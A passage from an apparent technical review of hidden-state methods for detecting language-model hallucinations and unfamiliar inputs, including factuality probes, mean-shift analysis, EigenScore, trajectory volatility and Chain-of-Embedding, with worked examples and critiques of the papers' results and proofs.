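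so scoring the average gives the same result as averaging the scores of the tokens. The order of operations that mattered so much for Mahalanobis distances makes no difference here.

### Errors inside long answers

A single score is of limited use for a long answer because it can't show which claim is false, for example when a biography gets one claim in ten wrong. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, instead train a probe on separate claims. Shin (2026) describes the steps in seminar slides on the paper. A second language model splits the answer into claims, and an automatic fact-checker labels each claim using sources such as Wikipedia or web search. The probe learns to predict these labels from one hidden-state vector per claim. The fact-checker is needed only for training, but new answers still have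 to be split into claims.

Han and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and report performance comparable to methods that sample many answers, with as little as one hundredth of the computation. But when Vazhentsev and colleagues applied SAPLMA to claims written by Mistral 7B, its AUROC for non-factual claims was 0.489, no better than chance. Their regression on token distances reached 0.647, and combining it with the best score based on the model's probabilities raised the AUROC of that score from 0.716 to 0.750. The two studies used different models, so the conflict may come from the data or the training procedure as much as from the probes.

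*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025) uses linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token while the model is still writing. The training labels come from using web searches to check which tokens belong to fabricated entities. Labeling entities avoids splitting the text into claims, but the probes can't catch a false statement about real people and dates.

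### How much of the signal is a shift of the mean?

SAPLMA and MIND use small neural networks, and other detectors have become far more elaborate. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that most of this complexity is unnecessary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three datasets that supply both correct and hallucinated answers: TruthfulQA, a set of dialogues from HaluEval, and FaithDial, another dialogue dataset. The models processed these answers instead of generating their own, and the dataset labels determined which answers counted as wrong. The probes used the last token's hidden state at the best layer for each model and dataset, which was always between layers 12 and 18.

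Let $\mu_0$ be the mean hidden state of the correct answers and $\mu_1$ that of the hallucinated ones. The mean shift is the difference between them,

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

The simplest detector measures how far an answer lies along this one direction. The researchers compared it with classifiers that can use more of the roughly 4,000 features. The results are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

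| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along $\delta$ only | 0.834 |
| $\delta$ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing $\delta$ | 0.499 |

One direction provides about three-quarters of the best probe's advantage over chance. The paper also emphasizes the last row, where removing that direction reduces detection to guessing. We should expect this from any linear classifier, because removing $\delta$ gives correct and false answers the same mean, so any weighted sum of the remaining features has the same average for both groups.

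The last row can mislead, as an example with two features shows. Suppose the second feature is noise $n$ with standard deviation 2, and the first is $n$ for correct answers and $n + 1$ for false ones. The mean shift is (1, 0), so $\delta$ points along the first feature. That feature alone gives an AUROC of only 0.64 because the noise hides most of the difference. Subtracting the second feature from the first cancels the noise and separates the answers perfectly. Removing $\delta$ leaves only the noise, so detection falls to chance even though $\delta$ was a poor detector by itself.

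Linear discriminant analysis combines features to cancel noise in this way, weighting them by $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each group. With shrinkage, it closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. This result is better evidence for the paper's main claim. The groups seem to differ mainly in their means, but using that difference well requires a good estimate of how thousands of features vary together.

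The mean shift accounts for less than 3% of the variance of the hidden states, so a method that keeps only the directions with the most variance can lose it. On TruthfulQA, Lee, Seo and Lim got an AUROC of 0.795 from the five directions with the most variance and 0.926 from five chosen for their relation to the labels. PALE keeps the five directions with the most variance in each group, so it may be discarding useful information.

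The researchers designed twelve more complex detectors to test their explanation, including one that tracks changes across layers and one that compares the hidden states with the model's vocabulary. Eleven were trained and tested on the same dataset, with AUROCs from 0.680 to 0.890. The twelfth only transfers a detector between datasets. All eleven did worse than the penalized logistic regression, which scored 0.952. But they were simplified designs for testing particular ideas, so the result doesn't show that the best published systems would also do worse. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states as the logistic regression also scored 0.952.

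Two other studies support the case for simple probes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that linear and neural-network probes differed by at most 0.01 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the success of leading detectors on the RAGTruth benchmark to a misleading correlation in the data. With that correlation controlled for, the detectors did no better than linear probes.

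High scores on ready-made answers may also depend on clues that have little to do with truth. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* compares probes given only an answer with probes also given the question and the source text. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the false answers, the answer-only probes did nearly as well. They couldn't check the answers against the source, so they were probably detecting something about how the false answers were written. The effect was much weaker on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers.

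Lee, Seo and Lim checked for such shortcuts. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.610, and correcting for length barely changed the probe's results. They also altered Qwen's hidden states while it answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Strengthening the component along $\delta$ made the model less truthful and removing it made it more truthful, which suggests that the direction has some connection to truth on this dataset.

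The direction learned from ready-made answers did not detect false answers that a model wrote itself. In a small test on 817 answers to TruthfulQA questions from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, its AUROC was 0.477. The mean shift between the model's own correct and false answers was almost perpendicular to the learned direction, with a cosine of −0.095. The 0.952 therefore measures how well a probe recognizes false statements that a model processes, but it doesn't estimate how well the probe would catch the model's own hallucinations.

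### Agreement among several answers

Sampling several answers to the same question avoids the need for labels. A model that has learned who wrote a novel should name the same author each time, whereas one that hasn't may name different authors. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers' embeddings instead of their wording, so "Austen" and "It was Jane Austen" can count as agreement. Each embedding is the hidden state of an answer's last token at a middle layer.

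Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the embeddings of $K$ answers to one question. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has $K$ rows and $K$ columns, and its entry $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between $z_i$ and $z_j$ across their features. EigenScore is the logarithm of the determinant of this matrix, which equals the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\log\det\Sigma = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i.$$

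With two answers whose embeddings each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1+\rho, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1-\rho, \qquad \log\det\Sigma = \log(1-\rho^2).$$

If the answers agree closely and $\rho$ is 0.99, the score is log 0.0199, or about −3.9. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the score is about −0.3, and if the embeddings are unrelated, it is 0. A higher score means more disagreement and a greater risk of hallucination. Identical embeddings would give the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, but adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix keeps the score finite. With a constant of 0.001, two identical answers score about −6.2.

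*INSIDE* interprets the score as the differential entropy of the answers in embedding space, a measure of how spread out they are. Like Chain-of-Embedding, which follows one answer from layer to layer, EigenScore needs no labelled examples. However, it requires extra computation. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't time EigenScore, but they found that four other methods that sample five answers increased running time by 315% to 700%, compared with 0.04% for SAPLMA.

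A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the lowest possible EigenScore, so a low score doesn't show that an answer is true. In the spelling example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered 2 and sometimes 3, so comparing its answers could have flagged a possible error. If it had answered 2 every time, comparing its answers could not have revealed the error.

This weakness may explain the results on TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' benchmark, EigenScore had a PRR of 0.619 on TriviaQA but only 0.023 on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues' benchmark has a similar pattern. The table gives AUROC for their Llama model and then for Qwen2.5 7B, with truthfulness judged by their BLEURT rule. CoQA's questions are about a passage, and TyDi QA's come from people seeking information.

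| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.54 |
| EigenScore | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.46 / 0.59 |
| MIND | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.65 |
| PALE | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.73 |

PALE leads in seven of the eight comparisons, but on CoQA with the Llama model it does much worse than both EigenScore and perplexity. On TruthfulQA, another baseline in the paper, asking the Llama model to evaluate its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with PALE's 0.73.

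Some of the baseline numbers also look suspicious. With the Llama model, the AUROCs of EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares the text of sampled answers, differ by no more than 0.0002 on three of the four datasets. Two methods that compute such different quantities would rarely agree so closely, so the EigenScore results for that model should be confirmed independently.

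## What does the change from layer to layer add?

A text's embedding trajectory is the sequence of its mean-pooled embeddings from the first layer to the last. Two texts with the same final embedding may have different trajectories, which a detector that uses only the final layer can't distinguish. Some methods use trajectories to detect unfamiliar problems, and others use them to detect wrong answers.

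### Why mathematical answers crowd together

The sum 1 + 3 and the integral $\int_1^3 x\,dx$ belong to very different parts of mathematics, but both equal 4, so a model that outputs only the answer gives the same output for both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this "pattern collapse" in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, which was titled *Trajectory Volatility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* in an earlier version.

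They counted the distinct tokens in several kinds of output. About 2,400 tokens of answers to number theory problems contained only 71 distinct tokens, while 2,500 tokens of translations contained 1,065. Simple arithmetic had the least variety, with 14 distinct tokens in more than 16,000. If the final embeddings are as alike as the answers, a distance computed from those embeddings can't separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones.

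However, the plots that illustrate this crowding use SimCSE embeddings. In the decoders tested, the hidden state for "4" also depends on the question, so identical answers to different questions can have different embeddings.

Embedding the question instead also has problems. In a small example, SimCSE gave "2+3+4=?" a cosine similarity of 0.65 with "8-0+9=?" and 0.83 with "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?", although the first pair is much closer mathematically. Wang and colleagues also computed Mahalanobis distances between SimCSE embeddings, using each of five branches of mathematics in turn as the reference data. They describe nearly half of the resulting AUROCs as close to 50, but only seven of the 20 are below 60, and all four are above 79 when precalculus is the reference. Question embeddings are therefore unreliable for this task, though still of some use.

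### Trajectory volatility

The proposed score measures how much a text's distance from the reference data changes between layers. Let $d_\ell$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance between the text's averaged embedding at layer $\ell$ and the reference embeddings at that layer, with $\ell = 0$ for the input embeddings. The average covers only the tokens of the answer. For a model with $L$ layers, the trajectory volatility is

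$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |d_\ell - d_{\ell-1}|.$$

A high score marks a text as OOD. The table works through three invented texts in a model with four layers.

| Text | $d_0$ | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ | $d_4$ | Changes | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| B | 10 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 11 | 4, 5, 8, 6 | 23/4 = 5.75 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

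Texts A and B are equally far from the reference data at the final layer, but B's volatility is much higher. The score has a weakness, because Text C gets the lowest possible value even though it is far from the reference data at every layer.

The score can also miss a large movement. Suppose the reference embeddings at two successive layers have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in each direction. An embedding that moves from (3, 0) to (−3, 0) has a distance of 9 at both layers, so the move adds nothing to the score.

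The paper's pseudocode, which covers a smoothed version of the score, ends by averaging the distances themselves instead of their changes. For layers 1 to 4 in the table, this would give 11 for A, 12.75 for B and 50 for C, so C would go from the most familiar text to the least. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, their results would support combining many layers, as Chen and colleagues did with encoders, but not measuring the change from layer to layer.

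### Testing on arithmetic problems

Wang and colleagues used MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, as the reference data. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and GPT-2-XL on 360 of the problems and kept 240 for testing. They used ten other datasets as OOD data. Five also contain arithmetic word problems and count as near shifts. The other five are branches of MATH, a set of much harder problems, and count as far shifts.

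To check that the ten datasets were unfamiliar to the models, the researchers tested whether the models could solve them before fine-tuning. Llama2-7B solved none of the 1,318 GSM8K problems and only 13 of the 395 in AddSub. But a model can fail at familiar kinds of problems too. One AddSub problem, for example, is an ordinary subtraction question about the difference between 0.4 and 0.3 of a box of baking powder. The paper doesn't report accuracy on MultiArith, the reference data, before fine-tuning, so the same criterion might have classed it as OOD too.

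The table shows AUROC × 100, with OOD as the positive class. "Input distance" and "output distance" are plain Mahalanobis distances for the question and the answer.

| Score | Llama2-7B, far | Llama2-7B, near | GPT-2-XL, far | GPT-2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 85.64 | 59.35 | 80.82 | 73.74 |
| Input distance | 75.89 | 60.33 | 86.26 | 83.22 |
| Output distance | 74.86 | 44.50 | 77.95 | 79.28 |
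| Trajectory volatility | 98.76 | 92.64 | 93.47 | 94.86 |
| Smoothed volatility, best of five settings | 93.25 | 56.99 | 96.54 | 94.19 |

On near shifts with Llama2-7B, volatility leads the best baseline by 32 points, and FPR95 falls from 84.65% to 28.39%. With GPT-2-XL, the lead is about 12 points. The main exception is AddSub, where Llama2-7B's AUROC is 85.84 but its FPR95 is still 82.63%.

Crowding doesn't fully explain these results. The correct answers are the same numbers whichever model produces them, yet the output distance works fairly well with GPT-2-XL and does worse than chance on near shifts with Llama2-7B. Crowding alone should bring the AUROC towards 50, but Llama2-7B's is 44.50, which means that its answers to OOD problems are, more often than not, closer to the reference data than its answers to held-out MultiArith problems are.

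The baselines also leave it unclear how much the path contributes. The paper defines the input distance at the first layer, whereas Ren and colleagues took theirs from the encoder's final layer. The paper also omits the relative Mahalanobis distance, which was much better than the plain one at detecting near shifts in news summaries. Comparisons with the distance at the best intermediate layer and the average distance over all layers would have helped too. Without them, we can't separate the benefit of measuring change between layers from the benefit of using intermediate layers.

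Because the test set was small, the researchers repeated each evaluation 1,000 times with different samples of OOD problems. The reported uncertainty is small, often a few tenths of a point. However, every repetition used the same 240 MultiArith problems and the same fine-tuned model, so it doesn't include variation from using another training run or reference set.

When used as a yes-or-no detector with Llama2-7B, the score caught an average of 94.69% of far-shift problems and 90.26% of near-shift problems. The paper calls this accuracy, but the formula counts only OOD problems, so it leaves out false alarms on familiar ones. Choosing the threshold required OOD examples, although computing the score does not.

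### What the path may be measuring

Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism they call early stabilization. They plotted the ordinary distance between Llama2-7B's embeddings at successive layers and found that the changes were small until about layer 20 for all the datasets. After that, the changes for MultiArith shrank again within a few layers, while those for the other datasets stayed relatively large. The researchers conclude that the model largely completes its reasoning on familiar problems in the middle-to-late layers and needs only small adjustments afterward, whereas on the other problems it still can't reason accurately in the late layers.

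A simpler explanation is that small late changes may be a sign of patterns the model saw hundreds of times during fine-tuning. Llama2-7B trained for 10,000 steps with eight examples per step, or about 222 passes through the 360 training problems. The test problems were also very similar to the training problems. MultiArith comes in blocks of 100 problems that share a pattern of operations, such as a mixture of addition and subtraction, and 60 from each block went into the training set and 40 into the test set. Small late changes would still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they wouldn't show that the model had reasoned its way to a correct answer.

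The score does little to identify correct answers. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right number, then computed Kendall's τ between the score and correctness. With Llama2-7B, τ averaged 0.161 on far shifts and 0.159 on near ones. Both values are about double the best baselines' but low for a score that detects unfamiliar problems so well. Each test mixed MultiArith with one OOD dataset, so some of the correlation probably comes from telling the two datasets apart rather than from detecting errors.

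Multiple-choice questions provide another test of the crowding argument, because every answer is one of four letters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B on each of eight high-school subjects from MMLU and treated the other seven as OOD. If the path is most useful when answers crowd together, it should have had a clear advantage here. According to the paper's main text, it beats all the traditional methods, but the appendix describes it as comparable to the input distance. The path did better on some close pairs, such as mathematics and statistics, and the input distance did better on others, such as physics and geography.

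### A theorem that doesn't support the method

The paper also includes a theorem about a simpler form of volatility, the average absolute change in each feature from layer to layer. According to the theorem, two texts are more likely to differ in volatility if their trajectories must end at the same point. The theorem assumes that the embeddings at different layers are independent, which is unrealistic because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output.

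The theorem also can't be true as stated. Volatility is continuous, so under the theorem's assumptions two random trajectories have different volatilities with probability 1, whether or not they share an endpoint. A difference is therefore no more likely in one case than in the other.

The error is in the last step of the proof, which compares the solutions of two equations, $Ax = 0$ and $Ax = -c$. The solutions of the second are the solutions of the first shifted by one particular solution of the second, so they don't form a larger set, as the researchers infer they do. In two dimensions, for example, $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = -3$ are parallel lines, and neither is longer.

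Fixing the endpoint can even make trajectories more alike. Suppose an embedding has one feature and takes a single step from a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If every trajectory ends at 0, the step size has a standard deviation of about 0.60. If the endpoint is instead drawn independently from the same distribution, the standard deviation is about 0.85. The case for trajectory volatility therefore depends entirely on the experiments.

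### Too few examples for the covariance

Llama2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from 360 examples has zero variance in at least 3,737 directions and can't be inverted without a correction such as shrinkage. Wang and colleagues don't state which correction they used in their experiments.

The choice could change the scores completely. Suppose the reference embeddings have two features and vary only along the first, with a variance of 1, and a new text lies at (0, 1) relative to their mean. One common remedy, the pseudo-inverse, ignores directions with no variance, so the text gets a distance of 0. Another adds a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.001, the text's distance is 1/0.001 = 1,000. The pseudo-inverse therefore can't detect anything new about the text in those 3,737 directions, while adding a constant makes the distance extremely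 sensitive to it.

Smoothing can also misestimate variance. First-order smoothing replaces each embedding with the difference between two successive embeddings, and higher orders take differences of differences. To estimate how much the first differences vary, the method adds the covariances of the two layers, which is correct only if the layers are uncorrelated. If a feature has a variance of 1 at both layers and a correlation of 0.9 between them, its difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. The method would use 2, which is ten times too large, so an unusual jump would look less unusual than it should.

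The researchers tried five orders of smoothing and reported the best result, which biases the smoothed results in the table upward. Even so, smoothing lowered the near-shift AUROC with Llama2-7B from 92.64 to 56.99. It helped on far shifts with GPT-2-XL, where it accounts for 3 of the 10 points by which the paper's best result beats the baselines.

### Chain-of-Embedding

Chain-of-Embedding addresses a different question, whether an answer is correct. It needs no reference data and no labels. Wang and colleagues average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each layer and measure two things about every step from one layer to the next. The magnitude $M_\ell$ is the ordinary distance between the two averages, and $A_\ell$ is the angle between them:

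$$M_\ell = \|\bar{h}^{(\ell+1)} - \bar{h}^{(\ell)}\|, \qquad A_\ell = \arccos\frac{\bar{h}^{(\ell+1)}\cdot\bar{h}^{(\ell)}}{\|\bar{h}^{(\ell+1)}\|\,\|\bar{h}^{(\ell)}\|}.$$

Some answers start and end much farther apart than others. To allow for this, the method divides each magnitude by $M_{\text{tot}}$, the distance from the input embedding to the final one, and each angle by $A_{\text{tot}}$, the angle between the same two embeddings. In an exploratory test on Qwen2-7B, correct answers tended to have larger relative magnitudes and smaller relative angles. The first combined score, CoE-R, therefore subtracts one from the other:

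$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_\ell}{M_{\text{tot}}} - \frac{A_\ell}{A_{\text{tot}}}\right).$$

The second score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow whose length is its relative magnitude and whose direction is its angle. It averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. In complex numbers,

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{M_\ell}{M_{\text{tot}}}\,e^{iA_\ell}\right|.$$

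The paper's main formula leaves out the division by $M_{\text{tot}}$, but the algorithm includes it. A high value of either score predicts a correct answer.

Suppose a model has two layers and two features. One answer takes a short path, from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 1), while another goes from (1, 0) through (3, 3) to (0, 1).

| Path | Magnitude of each step | $M_{\text{tot}}$ | Angle of each step | $A_{\text{tot}}$ | CoE-R | CoE-C |
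|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1.41 | 45° | 90° | 0.71 − 0.5 = 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Detour | 3.61 | 1.41 | 45° | 90° | 2.55 − 0.5 = 2.05 | 2.55 |

Both scores favour the detour. But CoE-C would be the same if all four steps had an angle of 10° instead of 45°, because turning every arrow by the same amount doesn't change the length of their average. CoE-C is sensitive to differences among the angles, not to their overall size. Two arrows of length 1, one at 0° and the other at 90°, have an average of length 0.71, whereas two at 45° have an average of length 1. Wang and colleagues argue that CoE-C falls as an angle grows, but this is true only if the angle becomes less like the others as it grows.

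Their own tests of magnitude and angle separately fit this analysis. On Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, CoE-C's AUROC was within 1.6 points of the AUROC for magnitude alone in all four subject areas. In mathematics with Llama3-8B, magnitude alone scored 74.50 and beat both CoE-R (72.54) and CoE-C (73.08). The angle was more useful for reasoning questions, where it scored 62.65 alone, compared with 55.57 for magnitude.

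### Results across seven models

The main experiment covered seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, five with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with at least 70 billion. Wang and colleagues labelled answers as right or wrong by exact match. The table shows AUROC × 100, averaged over the models, alongside the best of ten baselines that also need no labels.

| Subject area | Datasets | Best baseline | CoE-R | CoE-C |
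|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | 66.08 (entropy) | 69.38 | 75.22 |
| Reasoning | CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA | 55.18 (entropy) | 63.22 | 63.54 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 56.11 (agreement among answers) | 63.70 | 63.89 |
| Reading comprehension | Belebele | 59.31 (EigenScore) | 66.54 | 64.98 |

Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. CoE-C scores nine points higher than entropy in mathematics, and nearly 14 points higher with Qwen2-72B, where CoE-C has its best result of 84.34. Computing CoE-C takes about a millisecond, while Llama3-8B takes 12.6 seconds to answer a GSM8K question.

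Outside mathematics the leads are fairly consistent, but the scores are modest. The averages also include weaker results on single datasets. With Llama3-8B, the mathematics score is the mean of the GSM8K and MATH scores. If the reasoning score is likewise the mean of the TheoremQA and CommonsenseQA scores, CoE-C's 55.85 on reasoning and 60.47 on TheoremQA imply about 51 on CommonsenseQA, barely better than guessing.

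These numbers contradict the paper's earlier conclusion, based on density plots for Qwen2-7B, that the distributions of correct and incorrect answers "do not overlap". If that were true of individual answers, a detector could separate them perfectly, but the AUROCs for this model range from 61.85 to 76.68.

CoE-R fails on Qwen1.5-7B. Its AUROC in mathematics is 38.44, which means it usually ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. On knowledge questions it scores 49.48, about chance. The angle term is responsible, since magnitude alone scores 74.85 in mathematics. This failure is serious because CoE-R's main attraction is that it needs no labels, yet someone applying it to a new model would need labelled answers to discover that the score was reversed.

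CoE-C scores 77.22 on the same test. Wang and colleagues prove that an abnormally large step raises CoE-C by no more than it raises CoE-R. The proof is sound, because lengthening one vector in a sum can't lengthen the sum by more than the same amount. But the proof concerns unusually large magnitudes, and CoE-C probably avoids the failure on Qwen1.5-7B because it makes little use of the size of the angles.

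Answer length could contribute to the results in mathematics. Averaging more tokens tends to cancel out what is particular to each, so long answers may have different trajectories from short ones, whether or not they are right. Wrong answers may also be longer. The experiment capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and Llama3-8B failed to finish 6.5% of its answers to MATH problems. Most of these unfinished answers presumably count as wrong, and a detector could catch them by length alone. None of the ten baselines uses length by itself.

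A smaller test with Llama3-8B compared the Chain-of-Embedding scores with two detectors trained on labelled data, ITI and Su and colleagues' MIND. On TruthfulQA, ITI scored 83.48, CoE-C 74.74 and MIND 74.52, but ITI had been trained on that dataset. On MATH, CoE-C scored 74.95, MIND 50.67 and ITI 46.02. Neither MIND nor ITI had been trained on mathematics, so the MATH results favour Chain-of-Embedding when no suitable labels exist. They don't show how it would compare with a probe trained on answers to mathematics problems.

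### Is a trajectory a train of thought?

Chain-of-Embedding draws on the psychological theory that people think either quickly and intuitively or slowly and deliberately, and that deliberate thinking is more often correct. The researchers treat the trajectory as the model's "latent thinking path" and expect correct answers to take a more winding route.

The analogy to intuition and deliberation is weak because every token passes through the same number of layers, with no short route for intuition or long one for deliberation. The prompts also told the models to reason step by step. If anything in such an answer resembles deliberation, it is the sequence of written steps, and averaging the token embeddings removes their order.

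A large magnitude doesn't necessarily indicate effort either, and the angle partly repeats the same information. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) turns an embedding by 45°, while an equally long step from (10, 0) to (10, 1) turns it by only about 6°. Wang and colleagues observe that the intermediate embeddings of incorrect answers lie closer to the origin, which by itself would produce larger angles. Large magnitudes and large angles may therefore reflect the same geometric difference, even though the first are described as convoluted thinking and the second as unstable thinking.

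The trajectory paper also seems to conflict with this result, since it found smaller changes in the later layers for familiar problems, while Chain-of-Embedding found larger magnitudes for correct answers. Both can be right, because Chain-of-Embedding divides each magnitude by the distance between the trajectory's ends and includes the early layers. The models also differ. The trajectory paper fine-tuned its models on a few hundred problems, while Chain-of-Embedding used general chatbots. Still, the two papers don't support a simple rule that small changes between layers indicate a familiar input or a correct answer.

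### Following each token instead of the average

A more recent method, from Bu, Zou and colleagues' *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (2026), keeps the tokens separate. It computes the cosine similarity $s^{(\ell)}$ between a token's hidden state at each layer $\ell$ and its hidden state at the final layer $L$, so the similarity reaches 1 at layer $L$. They hypothesize that when the model is confident, a token's similarity is steadier in the early layers and converges faster afterwards.

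The method has four steps:

1. Smooth each token's sequence of similarities and find the layer $\tau$, from layer 10 onwards, where the curve bends most sharply.
2. Compute a stability score, 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to layer $\tau$.
3. Compute a convergence score, the average rise in similarity per layer after $\tau$.
4. Average the two scores, then add up the tokens' results, giving more weight to tokens that receive more attention from the last token.

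Suppose a token has similarities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 in a six-layer model, leaving aside the rule about starting at layer 10. If $\tau = 4$, the first four similarities have a variance of 0.01, so the stability score is 0.99. The similarity then rises by 0.6 over two layers, so the convergence score is 0.3. The token's result is the average of the two scores, (0.99 + 0.3)/2 = 0.645, and higher values mean more confidence.

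The convergence score contains less information than its name suggests. In a sum of successive rises, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{\ell=\tau+1}^{L}\left(s^{(\ell)} - s^{(\ell-1)}\right) = \frac{1 - s^{(\tau)}}{L-\tau}.$$

The path after $\tau$ therefore has no effect on the score. In the example, changing 0.7 to 0.1 would leave the convergence score at 0.3, as long as $\tau$ stayed the same. The score is also higher when a token is far from its final state at layer $\tau$. With 12 layers left, a similarity of 0.4 gives 0.05, while a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.008. This conflicts with the observation that motivated the method, that confident predictions often appear early and remain stable.

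The method nevertheless performed well in the reported tests, which used Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 examples per dataset. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC was 71.43. The best-known alternatives did worse. SAR, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning, scored 65.41, and semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among sampled answers, scored 60.31.

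The gains on question answering were smaller. Bu and colleagues claim a lead of 3 to 8 points over strong baselines, but with Qwen 7B the lead over the best baseline was 0.6 points on CoQA, 2.5 on NewsQA, 2.8 on Natural Questions and 3.3 on SQuAD. The 0.6-point lead is well within the sampling error for 1,000 questions. The time saving is clearer. Because the method generates each answer only once, it cut the running time for Qwen 7B from about 25 hours to about one hour on datasets such as CoQA.

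The baselines include neither trajectory volatility nor Chain-of-Embedding, so the comparison can't show whether following separate tokens works better than following their average. It also doesn't show whether following changes across layers works better than using a single well-chosen layer. In Lee, Seo and Lim's study, a simplified layer-tracking detector did worse than logistic regression on one layer, but both learned from labels, so the result doesn't directly apply to methods that don't use labels.

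## When is averaging better than reading a single token?

Averaging token vectors cancels some of their noise, but it also dilutes any signal that only a few tokens contain. The choice between an average and a single token therefore depends largely on how many tokens contain the signal.

### The break-even point

Suppose a detector uses one feature of an answer with $T$ tokens. A hallucination raises that feature by $d$ in $k$ of the tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Every token also has random noise with a standard deviation of $s$, independent of the noise in the other tokens. The hallucination then raises the average by $kd/T$, while the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{T}$. The signal-to-noise ratio of the average is

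$$\frac{kd/T}{s/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{kd}{s\sqrt{T}}.$$

Reading a single affected token gives a ratio of $d/s$ if the detector knows the token's position. Averaging is better when the number of affected tokens, $k$, exceeds $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This requires more than 10 affected tokens in a 100-token answer and more than 20 in a 400-token answer.

Real noise is unlikely to be independent, because the tokens of an answer share a subject and a style. If the noise in any two tokens has a correlation of $\rho$, averaging is better only when

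$$k > \sqrt{T\,(1+(T-1)\rho)}.$$

For averaging to beat a single token in a 100-token answer, 10 tokens must carry the signal if the noise is independent, but 33 must carry it if the noise has a correlation of just 0.1 between tokens. As the answer length $T$ grows, the required share of tokens shrinks towards zero with independent noise, but with correlation $\rho$ it never falls below $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is about 32% here.

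The table shows the AUROC of the average for a 100-token answer, assuming normally distributed noise and a shift $d$ equal to $s$. Reading one affected token would give an AUROC of 0.76.

| Tokens that carry the signal | Average, independent noise | Average, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

An unfamiliar style probably affects most of a text's tokens, which favours averaging, but a wrong name or date may affect only a few. Some evidence suggests that tokens in questions also contribute unequally to detection. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) describes a detector that estimates from the question alone whether the model will hallucinate. Its gradients, which measure each token's influence on the estimate, were larger for unfamiliar names and other critical words, such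 as "amniotes" in one question.

### Shifts that cancel

The calculation assumes that all the affected tokens shift in the same direction. Hofmann and colleagues give a counterexample in which every token changes and the average stays the same. Each text has two tokens, each with two features. In-distribution (ID) texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while out-of-distribution (OOD) texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them.

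Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. The method learns a vector $w$ and gives token $t$ the weight

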